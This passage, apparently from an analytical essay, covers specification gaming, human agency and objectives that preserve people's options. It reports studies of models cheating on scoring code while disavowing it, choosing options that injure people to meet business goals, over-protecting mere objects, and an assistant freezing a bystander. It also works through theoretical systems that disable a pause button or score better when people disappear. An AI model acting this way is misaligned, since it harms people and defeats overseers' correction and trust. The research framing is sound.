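2. A plan that reduces human presence, activity or options scores best on that objective.
3. The system can find this plan and carry it out.
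4. Nothing else in its training or instructions rules the plan out.

If all four are true, the system carries out the plan. They were all true of Pan and colleagues' larger traffic agents, which had learned only how to raise the average speed. A language model has learned a great deal about what people want, so the dispute is mainly about whether such a system would pursue only the stated objective and whether anything would stop it.

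### Wishes and perverse instantiation

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen event happen but understands nothing. A fire has trapped the user's elderly mother, and the user wishes for her to be far from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the wisher values.

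In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called specification gaming by a superintelligent AI "perverse instantiation." In his examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins, and an AI with the goal of making them happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. The people are still present in both cases, but they no longer need to do anything for the AI to meet its goal.

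The Outcome Pump can't understand a wish, so Yudkowsky's story supports only the premise that a terrible plan can score best. Bostrom's AI is far more intelligent than its programmers, which makes its behavior harder to believe.

### The common-sense objection

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker mocks the idea that a machine could be brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He thinks weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He also doubts that anyone would give a system that much power without testing it first.

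Richard Loosemore made a more detailed case in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). Suppose an AI concludes that it should make people happy by putting them on a dopamine drip. It also knows that nearly everyone objects, that its programmers did not intend this, and that its own reasoning can go wrong. A sensible system would take the conflict as a sign of a mistake. If it trusted its conclusion anyway, Loosemore argued, it would make similar mistakes in everything else it did and would never become capable enough to be dangerous.

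Language models have made this objection stronger. Training on human writing gives a model facts about norms and also teaches it to write what a person would plausibly write next. People asked for a road safety plan rarely propose emptying the roads. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as most people, which suggested that getting human values into a machine was easier than Yudkowsky and Bostrom had expected.

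### Knowing what people meant

Bostrom had already answered part of this. The AI in his example may understand that the programmers didn't want electrodes, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would use its knowledge of their intentions only where that helps it reach this goal, for example to hide its plan until nobody can stop it. Rob Bensinger made this reply the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

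People behave like this too. A tax adviser can know exactly what a law was for and still look for a loophole. The officials in Anping who cut off the power could hardly have thought that the national government wanted families to sit in the dark.

Loosemore's argument works well against a system that is wrong about a fact. If the AI believes people would welcome the drip, their objections are evidence against that belief, and a system that ignored such evidence would be bad at predicting anything. But their objections aren't evidence against the belief that the drip gets the highest score, and an AI could be right about both that and physics.

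The argument is more convincing when the goal is a sentence such as "make people happy", because a system can only interpret the sentence by considering who wrote it and why. Language models receive many of their goals this way. But developers also train them by rewarding completed tasks, often using an automatic check to decide whether a task is complete, and this can teach a model to satisfy the check rather than do the task. It isn't possible to tell from theory alone which influence will be stronger.

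### Models that cheat and know it

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

How often OpenAI's o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set that was mostly software work. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its behavior fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

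In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks in one set. Stricter instructions cut its cheating rate from about 90 percent to 1 percent on simpler tasks but helped much less on harder ones. On the harder tasks, letting the model hand the problem to a person worked better, reducing cheating from 54 to 9 percent.

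Training can also help. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that they had taught o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent. The trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

These results are good evidence that a model can know what people intend and act against it. But the models mostly exploited scoring programs, and a model that cheats on a programming test might still refuse to hurt anyone.

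*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will harm people to reach a business goal, such as a higher crop yield. In each scenario, the model chooses between an option that reaches the goal but harms some people, for example by injuring farm workers, and a safe option that misses the goal. In a control set, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects, so the sensible choice is to pursue the goal.

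The researchers also repeated the test with an added instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters".

| Model | Chose the safe option | Chose it despite the added instruction | Pursued the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 1.1% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 9.5% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 0.7% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 76.4% | 44.1% |
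| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 89.6% | 12.9% |

The models recognized which option was more harmful. Simhi and colleagues asked them to compare the harm of the two options on a scale from 1 (the goal-directed option is much more harmful) to 7 (the other option is much more harmful). Human raters averaged 2.14, Gemini 1.46 and GPT-4o 2.49. Gemini rated the goal-directed option as more harmful than people did, but still chose it almost half the time.

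The added instruction makes the business goal the system's only objective, as the argument's first premise assumes. This overrode nearly everything Gemini had learned about avoiding harm. GPT-5 and Claude did much better at avoiding harm, but they also protected furniture even when this hindered their goals, a fault related to refusing harmless requests.

The test's scenarios are artificial, and a model can't propose a third option, such as fixing the dangerous machine. Simhi and colleagues also added pressure by describing the harm as small and hard to trace, and by saying that competitors already accepted it. The tested models are all more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

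### Plans for safety and emissions

Few tests give a language model a safety, emissions or cost target along with the power to restrict people. The closest is in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026), where GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, played the mayor of a city of one million. Each week for most of a year, the model received the number of cases and set a shutdown level from 0 to 100 percent.

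In the simplest version, each infected person infects about two others at first, and a full shutdown cuts transmission by 80 percent. Any shutdown above 62.5 percent of full strength therefore makes the epidemic shrink. If only cases mattered, the best plan would be a full shutdown every week.

The model didn't do this. In one example with a single reported case, it kept the city fully open because a shutdown would have had an unnecessary economic cost. Otherwise it tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell.

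But the prompt had told the model to balance public health with economic stability, and to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions. The experiment is evidence that a small model can follow a balanced instruction. We don't know what it would do if told only to reduce case numbers.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan then added a paragraph to the prompt on how epidemics spread and how restrictions slow them. The mayor restricted people earlier and more aggressively, and total cases fell by about a third. In a second version, where residents also became more careful on their own as cases rose, the informed mayor achieved a similar reduction mainly by acting sooner, not necessarily by restricting people more overall. Pan and colleagues' larger pandemic agent had also learned to act early.

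Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, asked 31 models for advice on choices that affect emissions, such as whether the user should give up flying, how many kilometers to drive each year, and how large a home to heat. Following the answers would save from less than 1 tonne to about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, depending on the model. Nineteen of the models scored higher than the average German on measures of environmental concern and beliefs.

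Some of these savings come from doing less, such as driving or flying less, and others from changes such as switching to green electricity. Users can ignore the advice, and many people would be happy to fly less. The models had to answer with a single number, so their answers couldn't include an explanation or a question about the trip's purpose. In further tests on three models, the answers also changed with the role the prompt gave the user or the model. An environmentally minded user might therefore get stricter advice than a user who sounds skeptical.

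Neither study puts a capable model in charge of a town and tells it only to reduce a total. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026). That paper gives models goals, such as preventing a hundred deaths, that they could protect by taking harmful actions, such as impersonating an executive to change an operational decision. In the adapted test, the harmful action could be closing a footpath or keeping patients in bed.

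For now, the argument's weakest premise is that nothing else rules the plan out. Models usually work with instructions that mention other concerns, and they have some training against harming people. The cheating results show that these protections are unreliable, especially when the instructions strongly emphasize a single goal.

### Machines that are uncertain about preferences

Russell's answer is to stop giving machines fixed objectives, which he compares to wishes made to a genie, where the third wish is always to undo the first two. He proposes assistance games, in which a machine tries to give a person what they want, but only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's choices, requests and commands. It treats a stated goal as evidence of the person's preferences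 rather than a complete description of them.

Suppose a machine in the town considers closing the footpaths after dark. It estimates an 80 percent chance that residents would welcome this, which would be worth 10 points, and a 20 percent chance that they would hate it, which would be worth minus 20.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Close the paths without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
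| Leave the paths open | 0 |
| Ask, and close them only if residents agree | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Asking is best because residents can veto the plan in exactly the cases where it would be bad. In general, if U is the plan's unknown value to people,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting people decide, and the right side is the best the machine can do alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell used this reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) to show that an uncertain machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, as long as those people know what they want and act on it.

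The incentive to ask weakens if people make mistakes or the machine becomes more confident. In the example, asking remains the better choice unless residents give the wrong answer more than a third of the time. If the machine is 99.9 percent sure that residents would welcome the closure, an error rate of just over 0.2 percent makes asking the worse choice. A machine that has learned a lot about people, or is wrongly confident that it has, may therefore stop consulting them.

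A machine's uncertainty about its objective also does little good if it can't learn more. Russell points out that such a machine can average over the possible objectives and act as if it had a fixed one. Here the average is 4, so a machine that couldn't ask would close the paths.

A machine that is uncertain about people's preferences will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know, whereas the system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem drives omitted features to their minimum. But the uncertain machine is cautious only about features it treats as possibly valuable. If every set of preferences it considers gives a human activity such as evening walks a value of zero, no amount of observation will change that. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors in what such a machine assumes about people's preferences can also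 lead it to ignore an instruction to shut down.

Inferring preferences from behavior is also unreliable when people have already withdrawn. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. It could also wrongly conclude that a resident who stays at home wants to stay there.

Suppose the machine starts with a 50 percent estimate that a resident likes evening walks, then observes none for a week. The road is dangerous, so someone who likes walking goes out on only one evening in ten, and someone who doesn't goes out on one in a hundred. A machine that accounts for this lowers its estimate to 34 percent. A machine that models the road as safe, and predicts that someone who likes walking would go out on eight evenings in ten, lowers it to about 0.001 percent and would then calculate almost no loss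 from closing the path.

Russell's approach still improves on a bare injury count, because it gives the machine a reason to ask before it restricts anyone. But it depends on a good model of why people act as they do, which Russell lists as an open research problem. What the machine should do when residents disagree about the path is also an open problem.

### Faithful systems that narrow people's choices

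*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that even a system that does exactly what people intend would leave them doing less, because a capable system can change what they intend. A person with a few predictable goals is easier to satisfy than one with many, so the system does well by simplifying what people want, and it can do this without lying or having a hidden goal.

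They define agency roughly as having good options in the future, and write it as a sum over the goals available to a person at time t:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

The function f rates each goal by how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and how achievable it is. A system that follows intent picks the action it predicts the person would rate highest. That calculation does not include f, so Mitelut and colleagues propose adding it as a separate term.

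A plain sum can rise even when some goals are eliminated. If three goals are worth 5, 4 and 3, their sum, F, is 12. A system that raises the first to 14 and eliminates the other two increases F to 14. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the new value of any goal that has shrunk by a penalty factor. But an eliminated goal has a new value of zero, which no factor can change, so F is still 14. The penalty would have to apply to the amount lost instead.

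In their simulations, which are simpler than this formula, a person repeatedly chooses among four options that give the same average reward. When only random influences change how much the person values each option, the person keeps choosing all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation raises the person's valuation of that option by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. In the run they present, the person ends up choosing only one option.

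Such a small nudge can matter because it adds up over many steps, while random pushes mostly cancel out. Suppose each random push is somewhere between −1 and 1. After 10,000 steps, the random pushes typically total about 58 in one direction or the other, and a nudge of 0.005 towards the same option at every step totals 50. After only 100 steps, the totals are about 6 and 0.5, so the nudge would hardly be noticeable.

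The result assumes that the AI can change what the person values and that nothing, such as boredom or a friend with other tastes, pulls the person back. It also assumes that the options are equally good, so narrowing them does not reduce the person's reward. The person's total reward rises because they come to value the remaining option more.

The simulation therefore works out what would follow if an AI had this influence, but doesn't test whether real systems have it. Researchers have begun to look for related effects in real conversations. Mitelut and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that optimizing for intent necessarily leads to a loss of agency. A system could avoid this if people intended to keep their options open and could tell when they were losing them. Mitelut and colleagues doubt that people can tell, because people can feel in control when they aren't. For example, someone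 choosing freely among the three walks an app suggests may not notice that it has stopped suggesting walks in half the town.

Another objection is that people may prefer to delegate. Someone who lets an app plan every journey makes fewer decisions, but may be glad of that and still make as many as they want. Mitelut and colleagues accept that giving up some freedom for safety and predictability is normal. They respond by asking who has the right to make that choice for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all control could ever be safe.

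The objection is strong for reversible choices. Someone who stops planning journeys can start again next week. The objection is weaker if people lose the skill or judgment they would need to resume. Russell worries about a similar future, in which machines run civilization and people gradually become enfeebled. The machines might offer to help less so that people stay capable, but because effort is tiring, people may prefer to build machines that help a little too much.

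One person's delegation can also reduce someone else's options, as when the town's volunteer drivers quit because most residents rely on the agent.

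## Objectives that protect what people are able to do

Designers could try to keep people active by adding a measure of activity to the objective, such as the number of trips residents take. But this measure would not distinguish a resident who enjoys an evening at home from one who is afraid to go out, even though only the frightened resident has lost anything.

### Fasting and starving

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar distinction about food. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but the person who fasts could eat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* says the two have the same functioning (actual achievement) but different capability (effective freedom). In Sen's view, an evaluation should consider both. An evaluation can distinguish fasting from starving only if it considers people's ability to be nourished,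 as *entitlements and capabilities* (2021) notes.

An objective that rewards activity gives a system a reason to keep people busy. If 20,000 residents buy bread and medicine on the same trip, moving the pharmacy to the far side of town adds 20,000 trips without helping anyone. A hospital paid for every minute its patients walked would have a reason to wake people who need sleep.

Residents' options are a better target, because people who choose to stay at home still have them. But options are harder to measure, because only the trips people make leave a record.

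### Weights and floors

Designers can protect people's activity or options by adding a weighted term to the objective, such as a point for each trip, or by setting a minimum level of activity. A minimum doesn't require them to decide how many trips are worth one injury, but it gives no credit for activity above that level, so the system has an incentive to reduce activity to the minimum.

Suppose the town's system minimizes injuries and must keep trips to at least 800,000 a week. As before, frail residents make 100,000 of the million weekly trips and suffer 0.55 injuries a week, out of a total of one. The system does best by eliminating all the frail residents' trips and 100,000 of everyone else's. Injuries fall to 0.4 a week and the town still has the required 800,000 trips, but the frail residents never go out.

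A more detailed rule would prevent that particular result, but each version has its own loophole:

| Protection | How a system could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Points for each trip | Move shops apart so that errands take more trips |
| Floor on the town's trips | Keep frail residents at home while others make up the total |
| Floor on each resident's trips | Push people with flu out of the house |
| Points for each option | Close the bridge and open two nearly identical car parks |
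| Floor on each resident's options | Offer every resident ten trips at four in the morning |

The last two loopholes exist because a simple count treats all options as equal. Researchers have tried to define options more carefully.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is a person's action, and S′ is the state that follows. I is their mutual information, or how much an observer could learn about the action by seeing the result. The maximum is taken over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information a noisy telephone line can carry. *Empowerment* (2013) defines the result as what the person's senses register later, so a difference the person can never perceive does not increase it.

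*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains channel capacity as essentially the number of different next states that the actions can produce. Measured in bits, it is the base-2 logarithm of that number if every action has a certain result. For someone standing at a junction, it works out as follows:

| Paths from the junction | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Four paths to four different places | 2 |
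| Four paths, two of which lead to the same place | 1.58 |
| Four paths to the same place | 0 |
| Two paths, each leading to the expected place 90% of the time and otherwise to the other | 0.53 |
| Two paths, each equally likely to lead to either place | 0 |

Because empowerment takes the maximum over possible patterns of behavior, the score doesn't depend on what the person usually does. A resident who always stays at home has as much empowerment as a neighbor who is always out, if the same paths are open to both, so the measure passes Sen's test. Some recent work uses effective empowerment, which replaces the maximum with the person's actual pattern of behavior. Under this version, someone who does the same thing every evening scores zero, however many paths are open.

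Empowerment also treats every perceptible difference as equally important. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that no goal appears in the formula. A panel of ten light switches has 1,024 settings, which gives 10 bits of empowerment, while the freedom to visit any of 1,000 places in town gives 9.97 bits. A system that maximized empowerment would therefore choose to give someone the panel rather than the freedom to move around town.

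### Non-obstruction

Turner, who helped develop the attainable utility penalty, proposed a standard that does refer to goals. An AI is non-obstructive if switching it on doesn't leave people less able to achieve any goal in a chosen set. For every goal g in the set,

V(g, on) ≥ V(g, off)

where V is how well a person who wanted g could expect to do. Unlike attainable utility, V measures what the person can achieve.

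Suppose residents can reach the park or the library without help. An AI that drives them all to the beach helps those who like the beach best and obstructs the rest. If it instead offers them a lift to the beach and leaves them free to go to the park or the library, it obstructs nobody, and it doesn't need to know what anyone prefers.

The standard depends heavily on what would happen if the AI were off, so it becomes easier to meet once people rely on the AI, as residents did after the volunteer drivers quit.

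The set of goals is also hard to choose. Designers have to leave some goals out, because any AI in use obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. The definition also considers only one person's goals at a time, so it can miss that giving one resident a ride may take the last seat from another.

Being able to correct an AI helps people keep it from obstructing them, but not if the AI acts faster than they can respond. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyzed non-obstruction and a stricter property called shutdown instructability. They proved that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behavior, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

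### Counting the goals people can reach

Non-obstruction is a test that an AI passes or fails. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that an AI could maximize, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from a list of axioms. The AI never guesses what anyone wants. It calculates a score in four steps:

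1. For each goal a person might have, C is the probability that the person would attain it, with later success counting for less. The calculation allows for mistakes, habits and social norms.
2. The person's individual power is I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over goals.
3. The group's power is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people.
4. Long-term power, L, combines P across time and possible futures.

The parameter ζ (zeta) gives more weight to reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. A resident who can reach any of eight places with certainty has 3 bits of power. If each attempt works only half the time, the sum is 8 × 0.5², or 2, and the resident has 1 bit.

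The parameter ξ (xi) gives more weight to people with less power. With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits each give a P of 2, while one person with 5 bits and another with 1 bit give only 0.91. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. At this value, if one person falls from 1 bit to zero, no gain to a second person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it.

That protection is much weaker when many other people stand to gain. The 2026 paper proves that it holds against gains to k other people with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is one person when ξ is 1. In a town where one resident has 1 bit and the other 99,999 have 10 bits each, removing the first resident's last choice adds 0.5 to the sum inside P. Giving everyone else another hundredth of a bit, or about 0.7 percent more options, subtracts 0.67, so P rises. If everyone in the town started with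 1 bit, ξ would have to be about 16.6 to rule out such trades.

The list of goals can also distort the score, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, because some goals come in many more variations than others. If the list includes 64 television channels and one entry for seeing friends, losing the friends lowers the score by about 0.02 bits. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the score depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

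They also describe having the AI pursue another objective while never letting long-term power, L, fall below a minimum, such as its starting value. They warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy, as the comfort constraint sometimes was in the simulated Brussels house.

### What such a system would do

Most of the evidence about this objective comes from small worked cases. One concerns how many options to offer. Maximizing empowerment means offering as many as possible, but people make more mistakes with a long menu. If β measures how reliably someone picks what they want, Heitzig and Potham's system offers about

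(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, that is 19. They conclude that the system would avoid overwhelming people, but by the same formulas this person would pick the intended option only 53 percent of the time. With 10 options it would be 69 percent.

The system also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. The discounted chance of getting the intended result is 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once.

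Heitzig and Potham also argue that the system would make binding promises, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would usually split resources equally and follow social norms. Some of the behavior they predict is less welcome. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, and it would withhold things people could use to harm themselves unless it expected that they wouldn't. By the same reasoning, it could close a dangerous footpath if it expected injuries to take away more of residents' future options than the path provides.

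Its treatment of off switches is more troubling. It usually disables a destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently remove its help. It usually, but not always, leaves a pause button working. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system keeps the pause button working if the chance of a press at each step is below about 1 in 11. Otherwise it disables the button, so the people most likely to want a pause can't have one. The uncertain machine in the off-switch game had no incentive to disable its off switch, provided that people knew what they wanted.

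The 2025 paper includes one simulation, in which a robot and a person shared a small grid and a locked door separated the person from the rest of the space. The robot's objective counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, because many simpler objectives would have left the robot standing in the doorway. But the simulation had only one person, so it did not test how P balances people against one another.

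Heitzig and Potham want the system to favor higher-scoring actions without fully maximizing its score, because they expect the measure to miss some aspects of power. Full optimization could drive those aspects to very bad values, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Their approach reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Deaths and births

An objective that protects people's options should not improve when people disappear. The following calculations are not in either paper, but they use its formula for P with ξ at 1. Three people have 3, 3 and 1 bits of power:

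| People in the sum | Sum of 2^(−I) | P |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 1 bits | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| 3 and 3 bits | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3, 3 and 3 bits | 0.375 | 1.415 |
| Nobody | 0 | Infinite |

Removing the least powerful person raises P from 0.415 to 2. Adding someone with 3 bits to the remaining two lowers P again, even though the newcomer is as free as they are. Anyone with finite power adds a positive amount to the sum, which lowers P. This follows from one of the 2026 axioms, which requires that adding an infinitely powerful person leave P unchanged. An empty town therefore gets the best possible score, as it does under an objective that counts only harms.

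Heitzig and Potham don't use P this way, however. Their model has a fixed set of people, with no births or deaths. If a person who dies stays in the sum with zero bits, the first row changes to 3, 3 and 0 bits, and P falls from 0.415 to −0.32. So the formula penalizes a death if the person stays in the sum and rewards it if the person is removed.

The calculation shows that designers can't extend P to a changing population by adding up whoever is alive, because the system would then gain from both deaths and prevented births. It doesn't show that the system as described would gain by killing anyone. A newborn, who can achieve very little alone, would lower P more than almost anyone. Listing only the people alive today removes the incentive to prevent births but leaves later generations without protection. Both papers acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human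 may cause problems, but neither offers a solution.

Averaging would solve half of this problem. If P used the average of 2^(−I) instead of the sum, adding a third person with 3 bits would leave the score at 3. But dropping the person with 1 bit would still raise the score from 2 to 3.

L also falls as the future gets longer, because it adds a positive amount for every moment and then takes minus the logarithm of the total. Suppose P is always 2, the discount factor is 0.99 and the other parameters are 1. A town that continues forever scores −4.6, while one that ends after a single moment scores 2. The same incentive to end early made the walking robot fall over, and the remedy is also the same, which is to keep scoring the town after it ends.

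### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that serves one person can leave others nearby with fewer options. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* with a simulated user, bystander and assistant on a 5-by-5 grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. The assistant learns either to maximize the user's empowerment or to help the user reach a goal it has inferred.

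Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that moved at random. They estimated empowerment by assuming that people move at random, so the estimate measured what the bystander could do rather than what they usually did.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, maximizing the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, pursuing the user's goal |
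|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any decrease, so the rates don't show how much bystanders lost. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could also have a rate near 50 percent by chance, which makes the middling rates hard to interpret. The 96 percent rate is much clearer, because that assistant repeatedly froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. As on the highway ramp, keeping someone else still improved the assistant's score.

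The assistant that maximized empowerment could also freeze people, but it did far less damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because it calculated empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it planned around those movements instead of stopping them.

Other bystanders lost options less directly. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander boxed into a corner because opening the way out would not have helped the user. Relative reachability can miss such losses because a place may remain reachable while somebody else controls whether the bystander gets there.

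As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached a goal.

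That loss may be fair, since the user's earlier gains had left the bystander worse off, but somebody has to decide how much each person's options count. Yang and colleagues weighted them equally and note that there is no correct answer to check against. Heitzig and Potham's P would give more weight to whoever has less power, though designers would still have to choose ξ. Either approach also requires the assistant to know who the bystanders are and what they can do, which is harder on a busy street.

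### A test with language models

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied empowerment to assistants that suggest code. They reasoned that someone typing predictable code has little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the person has a real decision to make.

To find that point, a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text that a programmer wrote. The assistant trains on the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and the next three pieces have probabilities of 90, 90 and 50 percent. The combined probability is 81 percent after two pieces and about 41 percent after three, so the assistant learns to suggest two.

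Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which.

| | Empowerment assistant | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

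In tests with a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 percent compared with assistants trained on fixed-length suggestions. The tests used only competitive programming problems and small models. Still, the study is good evidence that an assistant can be more useful by doing less, without asking people what they want.

However, the method doesn't measure anyone's options. It uses predictability as a proxy for activity that people would be glad to hand over, which is reasonable for boilerplate code. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that notice when a person would predictably take an action and take it automatically. Outside programming, people value many of the things they do predictably. If a volunteer drives the same neighbor to the clinic every Tuesday, an agent trained this way would learn to make the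 trip before the volunteer does.

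## Oversight that can notice missing activity

Overseers who rely on records of events can easily miss an activity that has stopped. If an agent takes over from a volunteer who drove a neighbor to the clinic every Tuesday, the town's ride log looks the same as before, because the neighbor still arrives and no entry records that the volunteer has stopped coming.

Suppose the town runs a ride service with 1,000 riders. 700 are happy and rate it 9 out of 10, while 300 find it too slow and rate it 4. Each month, a third of the unhappy riders complain and a fifth quit. Nobody joins or changes their mind.

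| Month | Riders | Average rating | Complaints per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 854 | 8.1 | 51 |
| 6 | 779 | 8.5 | 26 |
| 12 | 721 | 8.9 | 7 |

The service hasn't improved, but its average rating has risen and complaints have fallen by 93 percent. The riders with the worst experiences leave first, and former riders don't complain or rate trips. Ridership never falls by more than 6 percent in a month, so an alarm set for a monthly drop of 10 percent would not go off all year. An agent that ran the service to maximize its average rating would even benefit from making unhappy riders wait longer, because the average would rise once they left.

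### Looking for people who have left

The simplest remedy is to report a measure of participation beside every measure of harm, such as trips beside injuries, or minutes walked beside hospital falls. For the ride service, the drop in complaints would then appear next to a 28 percent drop in riders.

Total ridership can still hide departures. If 279 newcomers replaced the 279 people who quit, ridership would stay at 1,000. The town therefore needs to count departures, separately for groups such as frail residents. Participation can also fall for good reasons, such as a new pharmacy opening within walking distance, so a drop is a reason to investigate, not proof of harm. If the agent is rewarded for participation, it may inflate the number, as it could with an activity floor.

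Comparing the town with a similar place that doesn't use the system helps separate the system's effect from other changes. Suppose weekly trips fall from 100,000 to 80,000 in a district with the system and from 100,000 to 95,000 in a district without it. The system appears to have removed 15,000 trips. But suppose trips would have fallen to 90,000 in both districts without the system, and the system moved 5,000 trips from the first district to the second. Then it eliminated only 5,000 trips, a third of the estimate.

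Such a comparison also has to begin before the system is in use everywhere. The Melbourne trial could remove bed alarms from wards that already used them, but switching off the agent would not bring back a town's volunteer drivers.

The town could also survey the riders who left. If the 279 former riders still rate the service 4, the average for all 1,000 original riders is 7.5, the same as at the start, so the whole improvement came from departures. But only some of them would answer, and people who have moved away or become too ill to travel are the hardest to reach. Others may no longer want to go out, perhaps because the service discouraged them. If an objective has reduced births, as in Russell's climate example, the missing people never existed and can't answer.

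### Recording the objective and its revisions

Someone has to choose these measures before the system starts and keep checking them afterwards. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this, called a reward report. It describes what a system optimizes, and the system's owners revise it for as long as the system runs. The model cards that developers already publish describe a trained model at one point in time.

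The format suits systems that change their surroundings in ways their formal description leaves out, which Gilbert and colleagues call exogenous feedback. Volunteers who quit because an agent has taken over are an example. A report has six sections, which the town might fill in like this for an agent that manages rides and footpaths:

| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The transport office runs the agent. This reward applies from January to June. |
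| Optimization intent | Reward: fewer injuries. Oversight metrics: trips by age group, riders who quit. Known failure: the score improves if frail residents stay at home. |
| Institutional interface | Those affected include riders, pedestrians and volunteer drivers. Anyone can contest a refused ride or a closed path. |
| Implementation | Injury counts come from the hospital and omit minor falls. |
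| Evaluation | The simulator assumes that people travel as much as before, so it can't show withdrawal. |
| System maintenance | Review every three months, or at once if any group's trips fall 10 percent below their January level. Log every change and the reason for it. |

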